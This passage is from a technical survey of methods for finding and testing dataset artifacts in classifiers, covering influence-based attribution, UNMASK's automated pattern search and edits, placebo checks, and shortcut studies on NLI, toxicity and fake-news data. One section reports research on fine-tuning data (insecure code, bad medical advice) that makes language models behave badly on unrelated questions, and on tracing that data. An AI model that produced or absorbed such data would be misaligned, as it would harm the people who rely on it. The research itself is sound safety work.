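
Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the variants on one planted artifact and two known ones. In SST-2, they added "dragon" to positive examples and "lizard" to negative ones, and counted how often one of these words ranked first. For IMDB, they used 100 reviews containing a rating such as "8/10" and counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. For HANS, they took pairs that the model had wrongly labeled as entailment and checked whether the top word in the influential training pair occurred in both that pair's premise and its hypothesis. The table gives the results as percentages.

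| Method | Planted word in SST-2 | Rating in IMDB | Overlapping word for HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the test input | 12.1 | 64 | – |
| Integrated gradients (IG) on the test input | 13.5 | 78 | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Relative influence + gradients | 50.6 | 98 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + IG | 30.1 | 78 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + discriminator | 67.0 | 48 | – |
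| Similarity + gradients | 48.7 | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + IG | 46.8 | 53 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + discriminator | 99.0 | 99 | – |
| Random word | – | – | 16.7 |

The best combination found the rating for 99 percent of the IMDB reviews, compared with 78 percent for IG on the test input. The zeros for influence alone are misleading. To get a word list from whole examples, Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in an influential example the same weight, which puts the most frequent words, such as "the", first. A person reading the same examples might well notice the ratings.

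How much the highlighting helped on HANS is unclear. With relative influence, an unweighted choice of words scored 32.0 percent, and highlighting raised this by only 6 to 8 points. The much higher scores for similarity have no such baseline. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so the training pairs most similar to them probably have high overlap too, and almost any word in such a pair would count as correct.

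The methods in the first two rows average the components of each gradient, the setting that Bastings and colleagues criticized. Using the gradient norm instead might have brought them much closer to TFA on IMDB. But the TFA variants that use gradients also average the components, so a better setting might improve them too, and the discriminator's 99 percent does not depend on gradients.

### Looking for unknown artifacts

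Pezeshkpour and colleagues next examined a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets. They read the training examples that most influenced its mistakes but found no pattern. After they set aside the words in a hate speech lexicon, IG on the misclassified tweets ranked the period, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&" highest. TFA produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

To check these candidate features, they masked each one in tweets that contained it. The share of predictions that changed ranged from 5.0 percent for "trash" to 33.3 percent for "white", compared with 1.8 percent for a random token. For "the", it was 12.7 percent. The classifier evidently reacts to many of these tokens, but "the" can occur several times in a tweet, so masking it may remove more text than masking one random token. "White" and "trash" are also doubtful as artifacts, because together they form an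 insult.

The second search used BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages. For questions the model got wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded these questions as "Is X and Y the same?", which shouldn't change any answers, but 10 percent of the predictions changed. They also tried "Is X different from Y?", which should change every answer, but only 23 percent of the predictions changed.

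The model clearly mishandles these questions, but they may not reveal a dataset artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the form of the question does not correlate with either answer in the data, so it does not meet their definition of an artifact. The model may instead have failed to learn how "same" and "different" relate to the passage. The search still revealed a real weakness, through a pattern in the questions that a list of words would show only as "same".

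### A study with nine graduate students

To find out whether people can use the output, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in IMDB reviews and recruited nine graduate students experienced with similar models. The artifacts were six neutral adjectives such as "cinematic", six common first names, or pronouns (male in positive reviews, female in negative ones). Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and a different type of artifact. In each task, the student saw ten misclassified reviews with the method's output and had to name the artifact. Students could also type in their own texts to see the model's predictions.

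| Method | Artifacts identified | Texts tried per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| IG | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| TFA (relative influence + gradients) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole training examples gave up early. This is the strongest evidence that a list of influential examples is hard to use on its own, at least when the examples are long reviews. The advantage of TFA over IG is less certain, because only nine people used each method and the study reports no significance test. Even with TFA, the students missed more than half of the artifacts, although they knew they were looking for words associated with a label.

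All the students' reviews came from a test set in which the artifact no longer predicted the label. Similarly, every IMDB test review contained a rating, and every HANS pair had complete overlap. Selecting examples this way requires already knowing the artifact, so the detection rates leave out the hardest step of the search. The hate speech search is more realistic in this respect because it started from the classifier's mistakes on an ordinary sample of tweets.

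### When the feature is missing from the test input

TFA can highlight a word that does not occur in the test input, which attribution on the test input cannot do. This matters when a model makes a mistake because an artifact it relies on is missing. For example, an NLI model that relies on "not" to detect contradictions may misclassify a contradiction without it.

Bacha and George created such a case with images. They placed a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep. TFA identified a training image of a sheep as the most influential and highlighted the red square in it.

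They measured influence by the cosine similarity between gradients, because ordinary influence functions mostly returned unusual images. To test the highlighting, they kept only the top 20 percent of an influential image's pixels, trained the network on the result for one extra step and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20 percent of the pixels.

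Another experiment varied the share of dog images that contained a colored patch. The more the network relied on the patch, the more of the highlighted pixels lay inside it. But the test images were ships with the patch added, so the experiment does not measure how often TFA finds a feature that the test image lacks.

Similar highlighting is possible for language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares two updated versions of a model and scores each training token by how much its log-probability differs between them. In one example, the highest-scoring tokens included the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". When the aim was to trace a writing style, the highest-scoring tokens came from first-person narration.

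### Tracing a concept instead of one prediction

Many of these methods start from a single test example, so the ranking may reflect incidental details of its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore trace a concept. They represent it as a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations $a(x)$, and replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction:

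$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Researchers fine-tuned language models on four datasets in which half of the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used concept influence to rank the examples by their effect on an "evil" direction, then removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. This reduced the bad behavior more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

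A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training text activates the direction, was about 20 times as fast and often did nearly as well. But it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have little in common with the questions used to test the model.

Kowal and colleagues argue that people who read the top examples miss patterns, disagree with one another and tend to see what they expect. They therefore grouped the training data by the features of a sparse autoencoder and added up the influence of each group. For one answer that recommended violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

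This grouping could help find artifacts that no single word reveals, although the comparison above covers only one answer. Concept influence requires choosing a concept beforehand, so a user searching for unknown artifacts could only trace directions for features they already suspect or try many autoencoder features in turn.

### Changing the training once a feature is suspected

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses influence scores to train a model to ignore a known artifact. In the first task, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones. Each training sentence began with "Negative." or "Positive.", and this prefix matched the correct label 90 percent of the time.

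They took one sentence and compared its influence scores from two groups of training examples with the same label. Group $A$ had the same prefix as the sentence and group $B$ had the other one. If the model ignored the prefix, both groups should be equally influential on average. Influence tuning therefore alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce

$$J=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{z\in A}I(z,x)-\frac1k\sum_{z\in B}I(z,x)\Big)^2$$

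Because $I$ is a cosine similarity between gradients, reducing $J$ requires second derivatives. A variant that takes less computation uses only the network's last layer, where the calculation simplifies to comparing BERT's summary vectors for the two texts.

The average gap between the groups fell from 0.093 after ordinary training to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained on sentences without prefixes. In a second task, the model had to recognize whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but the order of "the" and "a" almost always predicted the answer in the training data. The table shows accuracy on test data in which the artifacts were useless or much less useful.

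| Training | Sentence length | Main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Cheaper variant | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| No prefixes in the data | 85.0% | – |

Adversarial training, the main alternative to influence tuning, is meant to keep the model from representing the artifact at all. Influence tuning still beat ordinary training when only 5 to 20 percent of the examples were annotated with the version of the artifact they contained. However, these results are averages that exclude runs that failed to learn the training data. Both tasks had a single artifact that the researchers knew exactly, so influence tuning is a way to repair a model after the artifact has been found.

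Deleting the influential examples, a more obvious repair, may not work. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on 300 such questions and selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples.

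They then kept the questions in the selected examples and rewrote the responses. Responses that declined to answer made the models decline more often, and responses that attempted an answer made them decline less often. Rewriting random examples had substantially smaller effects.

The result was less clear for refusals of harmful requests, which were tested on one model. On one benchmark, rewriting the most supportive examples as refusals raised the safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples as refusals raised it only to 0.80. Rewriting the supportive examples to comply lowered the score to 0.33, but doing the same to random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.35. The examples rewritten as refusals also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

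Both ends of the ranking contained an unusually large share of examples related to unanswerable questions. Han and colleagues found the same pattern for word overlap, which was high among both supportive and opposing examples. A reader can therefore use influence scores to find the right subject even if the scores inaccurately predict what deleting the examples would do.

Differences in experimental design may explain why deletion failed for Luo and colleagues but lowered BERT's confidence by 6.0 and 11.6 points in 2020. Han and colleagues chose 10 percent of the data separately for each prediction and measured the effect on that same prediction. Luo and colleagues chose a smaller share for a general behavior and measured the effect on new questions, which is closer to what repairing a dataset requires. Their alternative, rewriting the examples, requires knowing what the new versions should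 say. That is easy for refusals, but for an artifact such as word overlap, someone would first have to decide which new sentence pairs would break the pattern.

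## Removing the flagged feature to see whether the model used it

Word counts, attribution scores and influence functions all produce candidate features. The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature in a test input and see whether the prediction changes. But any such change also alters other features of the text, so researchers have tried several kinds of change, each with its own side effects.

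### Four checks and what else they change

Suppose an NLI model receives the premise "A woman is selling bamboo sticks" and the hypothesis "The woman is not working", and correctly predicts "contradiction". The candidate feature is the word "not".

| Check | Hypothesis the model sees | Correct label | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the word | "The woman is … working" | Entailment | The correct label has changed, and the text has a gap |
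| Swap in a synonym | "The woman isn't working" | Contradiction | "Isn't" may go with contradiction as strongly as "not" does |
| Rewrite the text and keep its label | "The woman is on holiday" | Contradiction | Several words have changed, and the new ones may carry clues |
| Look for errors on examples with another label | "The woman is not asleep" | Entailment | The example may be harder for unrelated reasons |

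Masking takes the least work but is the hardest to interpret. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used it to check tokens in hateful tweets. Elazar and colleagues considered a similar test for NLI that would delete the whole premise and check whether the model's answer stayed the same. They rejected it because a model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs was not trained on a hypothesis alone, so its answer might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

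Replacing the flagged word with a synonym avoids the gap that deleting it would leave. Wang and colleagues used synonyms to discard words that a model did not seem to need. However, this check can miss a real shortcut if the synonym is associated with the same label, and an awkward synonym can change a prediction just because the sentence now reads oddly.

Looking at a model's errors requires no editing, so the inputs remain natural text. If the model relies on "not", it should predict "contradiction" too often on entailed and neutral pairs that contain the word. Friedman and colleagues found such errors for most of their grammar patterns, but could not rule out that those examples were simply harder.

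Rewriting the text comes closest to changing only the feature, because the correct label stays the same and the text stays fluent. It needs an editor who can remove the feature without changing the label, and someone to check the result.

### Why a model may leave an artifact unused

These checks are needed because a model may not use the artifacts in its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger explain that a model that sees only the hypothesis has to rely on clues in it. They compare it to a person who learns a task from examples with the relevant context removed. The person would have to learn the giveaways, but might learn to do the task properly if given the full examples.

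Training also pushes a model to use more than the clues in the hypothesis, because those clues often suggest the wrong label. In one set of experiments, RoBERTa labeled 70 percent of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91 percent when it also had the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote SNLI premises to change the correct label. They also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. They rewrote the hypotheses so that the third sentence had the opposite effect. RoBERTa gave the new answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

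A simple classifier that counts words and phrases in the full input got only 16 percent of the edited SNLI examples right, so the wording of the new premises did not give away the answer. RoBERTa must have related the two texts in most cases. But in a small group of examples, it stayed highly confident in the old answer, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong artifacts. The same model can therefore override an artifact in one input and follow it in another, so a check has to average over many inputs.

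### How UNMASK finds and tests patterns

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates both the search and the check. For MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
2. **Repair and merge them.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Merging near-duplicates and dropping code that still fails reduces 625 proposals to 172.
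3. **Filter by association.** A statistical test on 70 percent of the examples selects patterns that go with a label, and each must pass again on the remaining 30 percent. The ten best continue.
4. **Screen for errors.** Among examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, the model must predict the pattern's usual label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

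The filter in step 3 uses the odds ratio. If $b$ is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, the odds ratio for label $l$ is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p(l\mid b=1)\,/\,\big(1-p(l\mid b=1)\big)}{p(l\mid b=0)\,/\,\big(1-p(l\mid b=0)\big)}$$

If five of six pairs with the pattern are contradictions, the odds of contradiction are 5 to 1. Without the pattern, the odds are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is 10. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 to be flagged. The significance test uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

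For each original text $x_j$ and its edited version $x_j'$, step 5 measures the change in the model's probability for the label:

$$\Delta p_j=p(l\mid x_j')-p(l\mid x_j)$$

The model counts as using the pattern if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is significant at the 0.01 level.

### Results on MultiNLI

All ten patterns passed the error screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows the average fall in BERT's probability, in percentage points, and the number of different examples that GPT-4o edited successfully.

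| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT | Examples | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| They share over half of the shorter one's words | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40% of all their words are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
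| Only one sentence has a word like "never" or "nothing" | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | Both |
| The hypothesis has a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Both have absolute terms, but only one has a negative one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
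| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The list includes the two best-known artifacts in NLI, word overlap and negation, although GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of both. The three overlap patterns are similar, so they are better counted as one finding.

A feature's odds ratio poorly predicted the effect of removing it. Sharing more than two words had the largest effect, although only 39 percent of pairs that do so are entailments, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. But the pattern is very common, occurring in 88.5 percent of entailed pairs.

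A strong association does not guarantee that the model uses a pattern, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava present as proof of this, is weak evidence for it. The pattern's published statistics imply that only about six held-out examples contained it, five of them contradictions, so the odds ratio of 10 is very uncertain. The edits covered 27 examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had only a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. They still think the model probably does not use the pattern, because the effect was small relative to its variation.

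The same caution applies to RoBERTa, which they call immune to the three patterns that only BERT used. For "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", RoBERTa's probability barely moved (p = 0.91). The other two patterns had p-values of 0.10 and 0.17, from 75 and 47 examples, so RoBERTa may use them slightly. Training each model three times did not help with this problem, because every run used the same edited examples.

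### Whether the edits changed only the pattern

A rewrite can fail in two ways. If it changes the correct label, the probability should fall even for a perfect model. If it leaves the substance of the pattern in place, the probability may stay high even for a model that uses the pattern.

To measure the first problem, a graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits. The label was still correct in 94, including 45 of the 50 NLI edits. The five NLI failures were borderline, such as one that weakened "never" to "rarely", and would all pass under a more lenient standard.

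Even so, a few such failures could matter. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model's probability for contradiction fell by 70 points each time, the average would fall by 7 points, about as much as it did for several of the contradiction patterns. RoBERTa provides a partial control because it was tested on the same edits. Its probability barely changed for the patterns that combine "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", so changed labels are unlikely to explain why BERT's probability fell for those patterns. RoBERTa can't serve as a control for the six patterns that both models used.

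An example from Ravuru and Srivastava shows the second problem. The original hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The code counts the negation pattern as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A model that has learned to react to negation in general would still react to the edited version, so the measured fall may be too small.

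This edit also removed four patterns at once. When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK by default asks GPT-4o to remove them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each fall as an upper limit on that pattern's own contribution, if only the other patterns are considered. They add that no edit can keep every other property of a text the same.

### Toxic comments

On CivilComments, UNMASK again selected ten patterns, this time associated with toxicity. Six match words that name demographic groups, such as "muslim" or "black", and together cover six of the eight groups annotated in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". A seventh matches mentions of social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three match insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

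When GPT-4o removed the patterns together, all ten passed for both models. In one of BERT's training runs, the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 points for interjections, by 40 to 52 points for most of the others and by 67 points for insults. These falls are much larger than those on MultiNLI, but they overlap, because a comment that insults a group loses both its insult and its group name. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time and left the others in place. On BERT, nine patterns passed and interjections narrowly failed (p = 0.068).

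A pattern can pass the test without being a shortcut. Insults had the largest effect of any pattern on the list, but they are a legitimate feature, because calling someone an idiot is a reason to label a comment toxic.

### Sentiment words

On film reviews, by contrast, BERT did not appear to use any of the patterns tested. UNMASK selected ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, all of them lists of words or phrases like "terrible" and "brilliant". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough texts to test. The average changes were only 0.26 percentage points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB.

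The edits must keep the review's sentiment, so an editor who removes "terrible" from a negative review has to express the same opinion in another way. A model that handles the new wording correctly should make the same prediction. The result shows that BERT could do this without those particular words when the text expressed the same opinion differently. It does not show that BERT ignores "terrible", which would be hard to believe, or what would happen if the opinion disappeared along with the word.

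Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and see it as evidence that the test works. In their view, sentiment words express the label, whereas word overlap is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. A test that uses edits that preserve the label should therefore flag artifacts but not legitimate features.

The insults in CivilComments do not fit this account. They are as legitimate a feature as "terrible", yet removing them caused a very large fall in probability. Perhaps BERT recognizes few other forms of toxicity, or GPT-4o made the comments milder, or the other patterns removed at the same time caused much of the fall. In any case, a fall in probability does not reliably distinguish an artifact from a legitimate feature.

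Another, simpler explanation for the near-zero sentiment results could be that an IMDB review has about 230 words and usually expresses its opinion several times. If BERT gives the label a probability near 1, removing one expression will hardly change that probability, regardless of how the model uses the word. The experiment used one model and one training run.

Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the IMDB model to rely less on the eight patterns. With most methods its accuracy hardly changed (in one case it fell from 92.07 to 91.85 percent), and it did no better overall on reviews and tweets from other sources. This supports the view that the patterns were not a problem worth fixing.

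### Comparison with word counts

To test whether the elaborate search was worthwhile, Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with pointwise mutual information (PMI). The ten words with the highest PMI on CivilComments were all insults, so the list covered none of the eight demographic groups. Short PMI lists have this weakness because PMI favors words that almost always appear with one label. A longer list or a ranking by z-statistic might have included group names, which are common but less closely tied to toxicity.

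They then used each method's features to repair BERT by deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer, on data in which each feature is equally common under every label. They measured the model's lowest accuracy across 16 groups of examples, one toxic and one non-toxic for each demographic group.

| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% |
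| PMI | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the statistical filter | 65.1% |
| PMI with the statistical filter | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

An earlier study reached 70.1 percent with human annotations of the groups, so the automatic patterns were about as useful as hand labels for this purpose.

The ranking reversed with another repair method, product of experts. This method trains the main model together with a simple one that sees only the flagged features, so that the main model gains less from learning them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0 percent with UNMASK's patterns and 69.3 percent with PMI's words. Compared with the average of the three simpler searches, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on the non-toxic comments about every demographic group and less accurate on the toxic ones. The model had apparently become less likely to label any comment about these groups as toxic.

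For NLI, product of experts was the better method. A variant of it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6 percent, and lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Retraining only BERT's last layer lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and didn't improve robustness.

With the basic version of product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave 63.8 percent on HANS, compared with about 60.5 percent for each of the three simpler searches. That difference is uncertain because each simpler search had only one training run. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, UNMASK's three runs ranged from 37 to 75 percent, while the simpler searches scored about 40 percent.

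The edits themselves contributed little to the repair. On CivilComments, dropping the one pattern that failed the stricter test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. Dropping the pattern made no consistent difference for RoBERTa.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on pairs of language model answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They did not test a model, so the search could only list associations. On safety questions, apologizing and refusing a request for personal information was associated with the better answer, with an odds ratio of 161. This is probably a legitimate feature. On another subset, naming a Harry Potter house had an odds ratio of 3.6, which they attribute to the topics of a few questions.

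Ravuru and Srivastava note that UNMASK's code format also makes it miss shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style, which can't be written as a simple rule about the words in a text.

### A search on images with placebo edits

A fall in confidence after an edit could come from the editing itself. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this possibility with images. A vision-language model describes the images a classifier gets wrong or classifies with the least confidence, and those it classifies with the most confidence. Language models turn the differences into hypotheses, such as "waterbirds usually have a sea background". The method then edits the images based on these hypotheses and measures how the classifier's score changes.

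In the first of several runs, the confirmed hypotheses matched the known shortcuts in two of five datasets under a strict rule and four of five under a lenient one. The strict rule accepted only exact matches to a list of keywords that Alavi had fixed in advance. Most of the difference came from plurals, such as "animals" where the list had "animal", so the method identified shortcuts better than the strict score indicates. However, on three of the datasets, it chose from edits already designed for their known shortcuts, such as swapping the background.

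The test was much weaker than it appeared. In the first round it rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could test. Alavi then tried placebo edits, which replaced a background with another of the same kind, such as one forest with another, and the test "confirmed" 10 of the 30. It had compared each edit only with slight blurring and a small change in brightness. The images had also been chosen because the classifier gave them extreme scores, which almost any large edit makes less extreme.

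When Alavi also required each edit to beat a placebo, no placebos passed the test and all the real first-round edits still did. This showed that the effects of those edits were genuine, which the original test could not have done.

UNMASK has no placebo edits, such as equally extensive rewrites that leave the pattern in place. It only tests whether the average change differs from zero, so part of any drop in BERT's confidence might come from GPT-4o's writing style. Confidence barely changed on sentiment, which suggests that rewriting alone need not lower it much, but that could differ for NLI.

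Automatic editing can also fail to remove the feature. Alavi used a general image editor instead of the prepared edits and had a second model check the results. On the bird and car datasets, only 14 to 43 percent of the edits that the second model accepted had changed the type of background. A classifier that relied on the background would keep its answer when the type of background stayed the same. UNMASK's code makes this failure easier to catch in text.

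### Shortcuts that hide behind one another

Alavi also shows why a check should measure the model's score as well as whether its answer changes. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for a bird species, with 3 points from the bird, 2 from the background and 2 from a watermark. If either the background or the watermark is misleading, its 2 points count against the species and the total is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so the answer stays correct. If both are misleading, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong. Testing the background or the watermark alone would not change the answer, although it would lower the score from 7 to 3.

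In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, a test that counted changed answers detected none of them in three of five runs, while a test based on the score detected all eight. The masking test on hateful tweets also counted changed answers, so it may have missed tokens whose effect other tokens could also produce.

Training a model to ignore one shortcut can also make another mislead it more often. If the bird contributes 3 points toward the correct label, the background 4 and the watermark 2, a misleading background gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which is still correct. Once the model ignores the watermark, the total is −1, which is wrong. In bird photos with both shortcuts, training a model to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent when only the background was misleading, but raised it from 66.5 to 85.8 percent when both were. A repair can therefore work even if accuracy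 falls on some groups.

Alavi's one experiment with text was less encouraging. On MultiNLI, the search from mistakes confirmed only features of style. Training on the edits it selected raised HANS accuracy from 59.0 to 62.8 percent, but training on all 12 available types of rewrite, without any search, gave 64.7 percent.

### When the clue is spread over a thousand words

A shortcut can also consist of so many small clues that no single one matters. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular corpus of about 45,000 real and fake news articles, on which classifiers routinely score above 98 percent. The real articles all come from Reuters, and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

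Some of the artifacts were obvious. The corpus lists a subject for each article, and no subject is shared by real and fake articles. A classifier given only the subject had a perfect F1 score of 1, which combines precision and recall. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.2 percent of real articles and almost no fake ones. Word-for-word copies of 19 percent of the test articles were also in the training data.

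Without the subject, a simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.994. Removing the Reuters tag and the duplicates lowered it only to 0.981. Verma then deleted the words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier each time. F1 was still 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000, which included "said", "video", "getty" and the days of the week. Verma concludes that the classifier recognizes a news agency's writing style, and that deleting individual words can't remove it.

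Deleting words and retraining shows whether the data contains enough other clues to replace those words, whereas editing a test input shows whether an existing model used them. On this corpus, removing "said" from one article would probably change the model's output little, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the word.

Verma therefore tested the whole model on another dataset, LIAR, which contains short political statements rated by fact-checkers. With three different classifiers, the model scored 0.54 to 0.57 at ranking false statements above true ones, where 0.5 is chance. None of the classifiers was more accurate than always answering "real". The LIAR texts are also much shorter, at 18 words instead of about 415, so the test exaggerates the role of style to some extent.

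DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the same problem despite being more powerful than the word-based classifiers. It beat them on ordinary test data, with an F1 of 0.999. But when Verma trained the models on some subjects and tested them on others, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.26, while the best word-based classifier scored 0.81. Much of the fall came from a badly placed cutoff between "real" and "fake", but DistilBERT also ranked the articles less accurately than that classifier. Validation data with the training subjects would not have revealed the problem to a developer, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it.

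### Checks on larger language models

Ravuru and Srivastava tested only BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards. Elazar and colleagues tested models up to GPT-3, using their check that replaces the premise with a random one. This check needs only a model's answers, so it also works when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

With instructions but no examples, GPT-3 changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction for 92.9 percent of the altered MultiNLI pairs. This rate fell to 66.0 percent with one example of each label in the prompt and 62.0 percent with three, although accuracy on ordinary pairs rose. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have seen MultiNLI during training and memorized labels. One example of each label also lowered the rate by 18 to 42 percentage points for all three sizes of T5 they tested and for the smallest Flan-T5. For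 the two larger Flan-T5 models, the rate stayed between about 95 and 99 percent with or without examples.

A model can score high on this check and still rely on a shortcut. Random premises share few words with the hypothesis, so a model that answered "entailment" only when the two sentences overlap would pass almost perfectly and still fail HANS. The check also depends on the dataset. In a sample of 50 randomly paired SNLI captions, "neutral" was correct only 70 percent of the time, because many captions describe a man, a woman or a group of people, and annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same people.

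The researchers could train T5-large, and adding randomly paired examples to its training data raised the figure from 71.5 to 99.7 percent without lowering its accuracy. With GPT-3, they could only add such examples to the prompt. This raised the figure from 66.2 to 76.7 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.4 to 66.4 percent.

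## Tests in which the searcher does not know the artifact

Bastings and colleagues planted special tokens in film reviews, tested attribution methods on inputs that contained the tokens, and checked how highly those tokens ranked. Someone searching for an unknown artifact does not know which inputs contain it and may not recognize it when it ranks near the top. If an artifact occurs in 1 percent of texts, a person who reads the attribution scores for 50 random texts has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The searcher also does not know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

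### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whether the searcher knows the artifact. They trained image classifiers on three tasks: assigning X-rays of hands to five age groups, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognizing ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

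They then tested whether each model relied on the artifact by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model "spurious" (here "faulty") if it switched to the affected class more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for each of the three artifacts.

An attribution method turns each prediction into a map of important pixels. For a faulty model that sees the artifact, the ideal map highlights the artifact and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated photos. They used it in three ways:

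- To measure detection of a known artifact, they gave the faulty model an image with the artifact and compared its map with the ideal one. High similarity is good.
- To measure whether clean images raise an alarm, they gave a faulty and a normal model the same image without the artifact and compared the two maps. High similarity is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal.
- To measure false alarms, they gave the normal model an image with the artifact and compared its map with the ideal map for a faulty model. High similarity is bad, because the map blames an artifact that the model ignores.

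The table shows the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network.

| Method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, normal model (false alarm) | Clean images, both models compared | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
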